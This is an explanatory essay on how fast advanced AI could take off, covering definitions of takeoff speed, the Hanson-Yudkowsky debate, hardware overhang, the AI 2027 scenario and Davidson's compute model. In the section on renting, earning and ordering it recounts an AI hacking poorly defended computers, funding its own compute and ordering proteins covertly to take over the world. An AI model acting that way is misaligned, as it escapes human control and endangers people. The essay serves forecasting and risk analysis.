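# How fast advanced AI could take off, and how cloud computing, service markets and automated factories affect the speed

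## What takeoff speed means and how infrastructure enters it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond any human's. Researchers disagree about how long it would last. A hard takeoff would take between hours and about a year, too short for governments, companies or the public to respond while it happens. A soft takeoff would take several years or decades, and people would see AI systems of intermediate ability along the way. Many writers use "fast" and "slow" for roughly the same distinction, often with different durations in mind, and older discussions call a hard takeoff "foom".

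Takeoff speed depends partly on AI research and partly on deployment infrastructure, which is the data centres, networks, markets and factories through which a new capability comes into use. A new AI model has no effect until it runs on a computer, and little effect until somebody buys its work or lets it operate equipment.

### Training, inference, agents and chips

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, a computer runs the network on a huge number of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve the outputs. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's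 international scientific review of AI safety, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this refinement.

Inference means running the trained model to do work. The developer pays for training once, and then pays only for the computing each copy uses while it runs. The developer can therefore add another AI expert as soon as one or a few chips are available, whereas raising and educating a human expert takes decades.

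An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human help. For example, an agent can find a software fault, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail, whereas a chatbot explains what might be wrong.

AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations at once, which is most of what a neural network requires. Many can handle both training and inference, so a company that has just trained a model usually has the machines to run many copies of it. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for existing computing capacity that could run many copies of a new AI as soon as the software is ready.

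### Three ways to measure a takeoff

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and what he called strong superintelligence, an intellect vastly greater than all of present humanity's combined. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The moderate class includes some hard takeoffs and some soft ones, since it covers both an eight-month takeoff and an eight-year one.

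Clock time is easy to understand but hard to apply, because neither end point is a clear event. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) reports the researcher Tobias Baumann's objection that AI will probably pass humans in some fields long before others, so there may be no single moment when it becomes "human-level". Baumann preferred to track autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity.

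Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also defined takeoff speed by economic growth in a 2018 essay. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling, and fast if it does not. Barnett adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes more than two decades.

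*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a worked example. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was just over 1 and the total was about 101. The total therefore almost doubled in those four years, and modest growth in human output would complete the doubling. So the takeoff counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to 75% in five years.

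Even so, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be historically unusual. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output for cases where output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, around and after the beginning of agriculture, for which the estimates are little better than guesses.

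The third measure comes from *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. This period ends about where Bostrom's begins, so one could be short and the other long.

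The starting point matters even within one person's forecast. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that going from 20% to 100% of those tasks would take less than a year. Counting only tasks in AI research and development, Davidson put the chance at about 10%. The estimates differ because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research ahead of the wider economy, so by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would already be improving faster. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts even later in the automation of AI research. One of its milestones is an AI that matches the best human AI researcher, works faster and costs so little that a company can run it in large numbers.

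### One timeline, different verdicts

An invented sequence of events shows how far the measures can diverge.

| Date | What the best AI can do | World output (2030 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100 |
| January 2035 | About half of cognitive tasks | 150 |
| January 2038 | All cognitive tasks, at human level | 240 |
| September 2038 | Far beyond any human | 290 |
| January 2039 | Further gains | 310 |
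| January 2040 | Further gains | 460 |
| January 2041 | Further gains | 930 |

In calendar time, this takeoff lasts eight months, from January to September 2038. Bostrom would class it as moderate, but it is hard in the sense that society has no time to respond. On Davidson's measure it lasts eight years and is soft. It is also slow by Christiano's test, because output doubles over the four years from January 2035 to January 2039, before the first one-year doubling in 2040.

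Suppose the AI column stays the same, but firms and regulators hold AI back, so that output grows by only 3% a year until January 2040 and then doubles within twelve months. No four-year doubling comes first, so Christiano's test now gives "fast". Slower early adoption has produced a faster takeoff by this measure, though most people would expect the word to mean the opposite. An estimate of takeoff speed is almost useless unless it states its start and end points.

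### Fast is not the same as sudden

Takeoff speed is how long the transition takes, while continuity is whether progress stays on its earlier trend or leaps away from it. Barnett measures such leaps with a method from the researcher Katja Grace, which extends the past trend and counts how many years of progress at the old rate the new advance equals. A capability jump is a gain in what the best AI can do that is large by this measure.

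Whether progress is continuous doesn't determine how fast it is. Something that doubles every month follows a smooth curve and is about 4,000 times larger after a year. A single discovery, on the other hand, could lift AI well above its trend and then leave researchers stuck for a decade. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that once a laboratory has AI that can fully replace its staff, it can multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and that those AI workers might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. They worry about this scenario, which doesn't require a break in the trend. Davidson gave a probability of about 15% to a takeoff of under a year even if progress stays continuous throughout.

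Much of the older debate did not separate the speed of takeoff from its smoothness. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes a 2021 debate between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of hard takeoff, in which each position combined several claims. In the soft-takeoff view, investment is steady, there are no large jumps, and the world is already strange by the time human-level AI arrives, while the hard-takeoff view involves an abrupt change of phase. A smooth but very short takeoff fits neither view well.

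### Capability speed and impact speed

Davidson also distinguished capability speed, how quickly AI improves, from impact speed, how quickly its effects on the world grow. The two can differ widely, since a company with an AI that could do its accounts may still employ accountants for reasons of law, habit, caution or contract. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was that AI would take roughly three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do them all. His best guess for impact, if AI shared human aims, was about ten years from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%.

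The blogger Scott Alexander gives a similar ordering with different milestones in his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*. The "diffusion gap" runs from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them. (Diffusion is a technology's spread from its first working version to general use.) The "superhuman gap" runs from the same starting point to AI plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. Alexander gives even odds that the diffusion gap will last less than ten years and even odds that the superhuman gap will last less than four. If both guesses are about right, offices would still be adopting human-level AI when much stronger AI already existed.

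These are personal judgements, not measurements. The lag before impact also need not be constant. Davidson pointed out that a laboratory might keep its best systems for its own research and release them only once they were superhuman. Outsiders would then see years of modest change followed by a large, sudden one.

### Agreeing on the date and disagreeing about the aftermath

The same distinction explains why people who expect human-level AI within a few years can hold almost opposite views of what comes next. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, proposes comparing these views by how fast people expect physical technology to advance. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop technologies such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the old human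 pace, would those fields then make in each calendar year?

In a classic fast takeoff, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. Slow-takeoff proponents think the feedback loop also needs machines to take over the physical side of making AI. They therefore expect the acceleration to be more gradual and to show up earlier, though they still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI poses an extreme risk expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or just to prevent a slowdown.

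Some of this disagreement comes from loose vocabulary. Cotra notes that the people with the earliest dates for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive ability) tend to have a less capable system in mind, which leaves more progress to be made after it arrives. But some disagreement remains even when the terms are fixed. It came up when Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who wrote the rapid-progress scenario AI 2027, drafted a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay AI as Normal Technology. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups agree that AI able to do virtually everything top humans do, faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build such a system inside a laboratory,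 because it would have to learn from use in the real world, at the real world's pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) divides the argument for very rapid change into two claims: that automating AI research would quickly make AI far better, and that far better AI would quickly transform physical technology. Epoch finds the first claim quite plausible and thinks almost nobody has worked on the second. That complaint seems fair, because a forecast about software doesn't cover factories, which need a forecast of their own.

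### Three channels from the laboratory to the world

A capability jump could spread through rented computing, through services sold online and through automated production.

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a developer with a better model can start more copies without building anything. Bostrom suggested that a project might grow by orders of magnitude simply by buying more hardware. The number of suitable chips and the cost of outbidding their current users limit how much computing a developer can rent.

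Businesses already buy programming, translation, design and bookkeeping over the internet, and an AI could supply these without a body or a warehouse. In discussing the normal-technology view, Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* distinguishes adoption, in which people and firms choose to use a product, from diffusion, in which they change their procedures, organisations and rules to suit it. AI services sold online can spread only as fast as buyers come to trust the work and reorganise their own around it.

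Automated production means factories that build machines, possibly including more robots and more factories, with little human labour. The time it takes to obtain materials and to build, install and start up physical equipment limits its speed, however clever the designer.

These channels affect impact speed most directly, but they also feed back into capability speed. Extra copies on rented chips can do AI research, income from services can pay for more chips, and automated factories could eventually make the chips and the power equipment to run them. The channels also work on very different timescales. Software can start on a rented machine within minutes, while a new chip factory takes years to build today, so one capability jump could spread through data centres at a hard-takeoff pace but through everything that has to be manufactured at a soft-takeoff pace.

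## The case for a hard takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for a hard takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before any of this infrastructure existed. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. He also thought such a machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't refute his argument that machines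 could design successively better machines.

The bigger gap in Good's argument is that it doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit, in which one AI builds a second, which builds a third, and shows that the speed of takeoff depends heavily on how long each round takes. If each round took five years, the takeoff would be soft even with enormous gains per round. Good also assumed a more capable starting machine than the argument needs. A machine better than everyone at everything is already at the end of a takeoff, and the loop can start once an AI is about as good at designing AI as the people who do it now.

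### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the argument in late 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

In his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that scientists have improved their tools and methods for centuries, with each improvement making others easier, and that progress has accelerated even though the human brain has hardly changed. An AI that could rewrite its own design would also improve the intelligence doing the work. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which turns a steady income into exponential growth.

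Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement either to fizzle out, because each improvement led to too few others, or to run away. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which output can double in a tenth of a second even though each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the last. A takeoff slow enough for people to follow would need the strength of diminishing returns to fall within what he thought was a very narrow range.

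This step is weaker than it looks. One reader objected in a comment on the post that the growth rate in the compound-interest equation can take any value, and no special value separates slow from fast. Another pointed out that an AI's development starts on a human timescale because people do all the early work. Yudkowsky answered that one can judge how small a target is without predicting the exact path, as with an asteroid that might hit Earth. But that judgment requires a way to measure the target, and Yudkowsky declined to give numbers, saying that bottlenecks and windfalls would upset any calculation.

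### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the same dispute into a form that is easier to argue about:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further gain requires. A takeoff speeds up if optimisation power rises or recalcitrance falls.

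Suppose recalcitrance is constant. While a human team of fixed size does the work, the AI improves by the same amount every year. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the effort grows with its ability, so it improves by the same percentage every year. If recalcitrance also falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the growth in effort, and the AI again improves by the same amount every year. The formula doesn't determine which of these will happen, and whether software research speeds itself up has to be measured.

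Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level included spare hardware and spare content. An AI that had just learned to read well could absorb the internet very quickly. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a participant asked why an AI would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. This was a good objection, because language models are trained on an enormous amount of text and gain the benefit long before they match people at most work. The same participant doubted that cheap, useful hardware would still be unused.

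### Hardware that waits for software

The best argument that it might be is in Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They began with a forecast popular among AI researchers such as Hans Moravec: computers will soon match the brain's processing power cheaply, and human-level AI will follow within about two decades. Critics replied that a powerful computer doesn't tell anyone how to write a mind. Shulman and Sandberg asked what follows if the critics are right. The steps, which Sandberg's summary *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explains, are roughly these:

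1. AI is waiting for ideas, which come slowly and unpredictably.
2. Meanwhile chips keep getting cheaper, well past the point at which they could run a human-level AI.
3. When somebody finds the last missing idea, there is far more hardware around than one AI needs.
4. The developer can run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version.
5. The copies go to work on improving AI, and progress is abrupt.

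As an example with invented numbers, suppose hardware for one human-level AI costs $1 million when it first becomes available, and the price halves every two years. A project with $100 million could run 100 copies if the software were ready then, or about 100,000 if the software arrived twenty years later.

If hardware is the constraint instead, the first human-level AI uses nearly all the computing its developers can afford. They can't add many copies until chips improve, so the takeoff starts at about the pace of the chip industry. The takeoff should therefore be soft if AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late. Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive late and take off smoothly.

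As evidence that ideas are the bottleneck, Sandberg noted that since 1970 computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg inferred that some research can't be hurried, and that 10,000 people probably can't do in one year what 1,000 do in ten. If so, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher would run into the same problem. Copies that think faster would do better, except when they have to wait for an experiment.

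Modern AI fits neither branch neatly. As in the soft case, developers train their best models on about as much hardware as they can afford. But once training ends, they can use the same machines to run copies of the model, so a large overhang appears without a twenty-year wait. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, soon after AI can do AI research unaided, developers could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers.

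### What digital workers have that people lack

A new copy of an AI chip designer starts with everything the original has learned. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman's guest post for the Hanson debate, discusses workers that are computer simulations of human brains. A project that could simulate its own engineers and run them faster than real time would have a better engineering team to improve the simulations.

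Speed is a separate advantage. Salamon (2011) pointed out that software, unlike a brain, can move to faster hardware when it becomes available. Yudkowsky noted that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. One thought may take a processor a vast number of steps, so an AI wouldn't necessarily think twenty million times faster than a person, but even a much smaller advantage would matter. An AI that worked ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would get through a 2,000-hour working year in just over eight days.

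Digital workers can also pool what they learn. A developer can train one model on the results of every copy's work, then replace all the copies with the new version. Human workers have to pass on experience through meetings, manuals and apprenticeships.

Yudkowsky thought that making one mind larger might gain more than making many copies of it. A thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field aren't equal to one scientist who has read them all and can connect them, just as four chimpanzees don't add up to a human. This is plausible, but in 2008 nobody had observed such a mind to test it. Yudkowsky admitted that the same was true of the opposite view, that groups are inherently better.

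### Renting, earning and ordering

An AI could use suppliers, customers and equipment that already exist, whereas a new industry usually has to find its own, which can take decades.

Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it had already planned. Even if acquiring 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, those improvements would take five years, and every later improvement would apply to all the new machines. The AI might get this computing power by breaking into poorly defended computers, or it might simply rent more from a cloud provider.

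The AI could earn the rent by selling services. In Yudkowsky's example, a service with practically unlimited demand would pay for all the AI's computing while using half of it. If an hour of the AI's work sells for twice the cost of the computing, half the copies can cover the rent for all of them, and the other half can do AI research at no net cost. The scheme fails if the AI sells so much work that the price collapses, or if buyers take months to trust it. Another participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion observed that the scheme helps a small project more than a large one, because a project with a government's budget doesn't need the AI's earnings.

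The AI could order physical goods from existing manufacturers. Hanson thought that relying on outside factories would make it harder for an AI to build anything in secret. Yudkowsky replied that laboratories already ordered custom-made proteins, and that a clever AI could do the same without raising an alarm. Hanson doubted that a few mail-order proteins were enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought they might be, because living cells build proteins with molecular machinery that is fairly general and can copy itself.

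They disagreed mainly about how much an AI could work out in its first week. An AI wouldn't need exceptional intelligence to order motors and circuit boards from a catalogue, but the parts would arrive at the usual speed. Physical production could grow at a hard-takeoff pace only if the AI found a much faster way to make things, or if factories multiplied quickly by more familiar means.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

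In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues turned the argument into a story with specific dates. They published it after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind.

In mid-2025 AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and trains Agent-1, designed mainly to help with AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, so a week's work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. Late that year it releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

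Agent-2 follows in January 2027. It builds and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but it decides which experiments are worth running only about as well as a below-average OpenBrain scientist. It triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain updates it every day on data that the previous day's version produced. OpenBrain keeps it for internal use, and in February Chinese spies steal it. During the rest of the year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The story then has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

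The scenario allows for diminishing returns. In one example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, the cost of training a given model has been halving every year when AI makes research 100 times faster. The cost then halves every 3.65 days, but only five to ten times before progress levels off, for a total reduction of about 30-fold to 1,000-fold within weeks.

*AI 2027* illustrates how events could go, but it isn't evidence that they will go that way. It says the 2027 stretch could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. That stretch takes roughly a year, so the range is about ten weeks to five years, which includes both hard and soft takeoffs.

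The dates have also needed correcting. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, though their median estimates had been somewhat later. They now direct readers to newer forecasts from January 2026. A later arrival of AGI wouldn't by itself slow the takeoff, and by Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning it could speed the takeoff up.

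### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can enter and dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the business plan. The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for thinking. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few teams have been so far ahead, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

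If AI is like this, many firms will improve it together and none will get very far ahead. Hanson's *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) stresses that the opposite view requires more than machines becoming very clever soon. It also requires one small team to improve its AI faster than the rest of the world put together, including every other AI team. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), Hanson adds that it is rare for a technology to advance in one great lump, to improve abilities broadly, or to stay secret for long, and rarer still for it to do all three.

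Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop never closed because better tools helped the engineers but did not improve their brains. He also argued that an AI's improvements would tend to stay with the AI that made them, because AI programs had such different designs that they could hardly exchange what they had learned. An AI could alter its own code more easily than it could sell the alteration to a program with a different design. Any AIs able to understand and adopt each other's improvements could already do AI research, so a takeoff should have begun by then. Yudkowsky did not expect AIs to be narrow specialists either. An AI that matched people at biological research would need so many general abilities that it could learn other jobs too, just as an economy that can make toasters can make light bulbs.

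The leading models are generalists, so the point about general ability has held up well. The point about incompatible designs has not, because most leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer, and a method that works in one company's model often works in another's.

But Hanson's objection mainly counts against one team overtaking everyone else, which a hard takeoff doesn't require. Thousands of firms could trade improvements and still go through the whole transition within a year. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2008 that human brains couldn't adopt AIs' gains even if the AIs shared them widely. The thousands of small insights Hanson describes would slow the transition only if AI workers couldn't find them quickly, for instance because they had to wait for human customers to try each product.

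### What has to be true

A hard takeoff in capability depends on several premises:

- AI can do almost all of AI research, including the choice of what to try next. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times faster.
- Better AI finds improvements faster than they become harder to find, and can do so on existing chips.
- Each round of improvement is short, even counting the time for experiments and training.
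- The developer has enough computing to run many copies, and the extra copies add useful work.

Shulman and Sandberg's version also requires the last step to human-level AI to be sudden. If AI improved gradually, developers would use the spare hardware along the way.

The rest of the world would change as fast only if buyers took up AI services within weeks or months and factories turned out robots, chips and power equipment far faster than they do now. For a single developer to come out ahead of everyone else, its rivals would have to fail to copy or rediscover its advances throughout the takeoff.

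## The case for a soft takeoff

Hanson's objection was about whether one team could get far ahead of everyone else. In the 2018 essay that introduced the four-year doubling test, Christiano argued that just before anyone built an extremely powerful AI, people would probably already be using slightly weaker AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of Yudkowsky's comments on the essay, quotes most of the main steps in the argument.

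### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have one that is slightly less intelligent. That AI would still be enormously useful, so its owners would put it to work, and the economy would grow almost as fast as it would with the better version. The same reasoning applies to each earlier AI, so weaker AIs will already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful one arrives.

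The profit motive should keep each advance in AI small. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily. Suppose a company could raise $20 billion to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have profited by spending $10 billion on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and using it until the better one appeared. A big jump would mean that every investor had missed this opportunity.

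Christiano considered several ways this argument could fail. AGI might depend on one missing insight, but he thought this was historically uncommon and that single insights had so far contributed relatively little to useful AI. AI might also be nearly useless until it was general enough to learn anything a person can. He replied that designers would then accept a slow or expensive AI to get that generality early, so the first general AIs would be weak. He also argued that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it.

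Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any economic change on record. He expected world output to double over eight years, which takes growth of about 9% a year, before it first doubled in two. From 1950 to 1973, one of the fastest periods of growth in history, output grew about 5% a year. He described a slow takeoff as one where growth spends some time around 30% a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in under three years, and a fast takeoff as one where growth goes straight from 3% to 3,000%. He gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

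### Davidson's model of the approach

Christiano's argument doesn't show how long each stage would last. Davidson tried to calculate this in the full 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. The central quantity is effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI with the quality of the methods:

effective compute = efficiency of AI software × calculations per dollar × dollars spent on training

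If a new method halves the calculations needed to train an equally good model, effective compute doubles, as it would if the developer used twice as many chips.

Davidson guessed that with the methods of 2020 it would take about 10³² operations to train AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10³⁶ for AI that could readily do them all. ("Readily" means that firms could make the switch profitably within a year.) That gap is 10,000-fold, but Davidson thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which suggests it is about 100,000-fold. Extrapolating from the link between brain size and IQ in humans suggests a gap of only about 100-fold.

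Davidson next estimated how fast developers would cross the gap. With no help from AI, rising investment would roughly triple effective compute each year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. Allowing for more bottlenecks lengthens this to about 12 years, and AI's help along the way cuts it to five. Across many runs of the model with different plausible inputs, the median was about three years. Crossing the gap took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

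Part of that help is money, because AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, annual spending was only about $20 billion on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily do about 6% of tasks, and that the share of the world's AI computing used in the largest training run would then triple each year until it reached a ceiling.

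AI also supplies labour. If it takes over half the tasks in a research project, the staff can concentrate on the other half, and the work goes twice as fast even if the AI works no faster than they do. With unlimited AI workers, the speed-up could reach about eightfold, but no more, because the human half still limits the pace.

The odds depend heavily on how much computing AGI needs. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave these, assuming AGI arrives by 2100:

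| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | If AGI needs about 10³⁶ operations | If AGI needs about 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI needs less computing, the gap can't be as wide. When takeoff began, the largest training run would probably also use only a small share of the world's chips, so developers could cross much of the gap just by using more of them.

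All these durations end when AI reaches human level. Davidson expected the next step, from AGI to superintelligence, to take less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. So the forecast describes a soft takeoff only until AI reaches human level, and a hard one after that. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the forecast to the face of Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

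In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. The reviewer's most serious criticism was of the evidence for the gap between the easiest useful task for AI and the hardest. Progress within a single field such as Go is weak evidence of the size of this gap. The reviewer also argued that several of Davidson's estimates were really minimums, so the largest should be used rather than an average, which would make takeoff slower. But the reviewer thought a fast takeoff more likely than Davidson did, because a new technique could take AI across this gap within a few years. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which an AI writes out its reasoning before it answers. Davidson's model treats every software improvement as a saving in computing, so it can't represent a technique that gives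 AI a new kind of ability.

### How the forecast has aged

Several of Davidson's inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that after the "wake-up", spending on AI chips would double about every three years, and that calculations per dollar would at first double at the same rate. Together these would double the computing the world buys about every 18 months. Epoch AI has since found that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, a result listed among the sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Davidson also assumed that AI software doubles in efficiency only every two and a half years, though measurements in particular fields mostly pointed to one or two years.

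In 2023 Davidson thought AI couldn't readily automate even 1% of cognitive tasks and that AGI was unlikely by 2030. The model's median date was 2043. As of late 2026, leading AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so those dates look too late. If AGI comes much earlier, either it needs less computing than Davidson guessed or effective compute has grown faster. Either would shorten takeoff in the model, so the right-hand column of the table is probably the better guide now.

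A later forecast, however, suggests slower progress in the early stages. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo (2026) announced tentative plans in April to update the group's forecasts every quarter, which suggests that any of these numbers may be out of date within months.

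Davidson's focus has also shifted. The 2023 report concentrated on the approach to AGI, which Davidson then considered the most likely source of a fast takeoff. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, examines what happens once AI can design and build better AI. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs and chip production respectively. The software loop could run without new factories, so a soft takeoff in chips wouldn't guarantee a soft takeoff in AI.

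### What early use does to an overhang

The abrupt takeoff that Shulman and Sandberg describe requires spare hardware to accumulate before a software breakthrough. Cloud services and open markets make that less likely. A company whose AI can do a tenth of a bookkeeper's work can start selling it at once. Any chips it buys or rents with the income go straight into use, and customers begin to adapt their software, contracts and checks. When a better model comes out, it runs on the same machines and serves the same customers.

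Suppose five successive models can each take over another tenth of an accounting firm's work. If the firm adopts each model as it is released, its work changes by at most a tenth at a time, but if it skips the first four and adopts the fifth, half the work changes at once. Open markets also make skipping a stage costly for a developer, because a rival can sell the intermediate product instead.

This argument is convincing for idle chips and unmet demand. It is weaker for improvements in AI software that nobody has found yet, because selling today's AI doesn't use those up. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* suggests that early spending can make takeoff faster. In that model, takeoff begins when investment, hardware and software together reach a fixed level of capability. Developers who reach that level sooner by spending more have made less progress in software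 by then, so more easy software gains remain. They also own bigger training clusters, which can run more AI researchers to find those gains. When investors used up the room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of progress roughly doubled.

Many of the model's inputs are arbitrary, so only the direction of the effect is informative. One reader also objected that the room for extra spending isn't fixed, because the world makes more AI chips each year, so early spending helps more than the model implies. If investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, early spending doesn't change the peak. The same post argues that capable open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, might soften takeoff. Most people who work on them can't afford giant training runs, so they look for software improvements instead, which leaves fewer easy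 ones to find when takeoff starts.

Some people want early deployment for this reason. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that a slow takeoff alone doesn't justify hurrying. Time during takeoff would also have to be worth more than the time lost before it, perhaps because safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems.

### Stages that nobody outside sees

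Christiano's argument depends on the weaker AIs being in use, because a laboratory prototype changes very little. Yudkowsky expected the decisive AI to be a research prototype far ahead of anything on sale. Davidson thought laboratories might keep their best systems for their own research. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity.

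On the other hand, chips cost money, so even a company that put its own research first would probably sell something to bring in income and investors. Other companies could specialise in selling. Secrecy also matters less if takeoff is slow. If companies keep each model to themselves for three months, outsiders miss little of a ten-year takeoff but half of a six-month one.

### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that having 95% of a technology often doesn't produce even 10% of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those weren't just slightly slower versions of it. He knew of no earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but are nowhere close to reaching the Moon.

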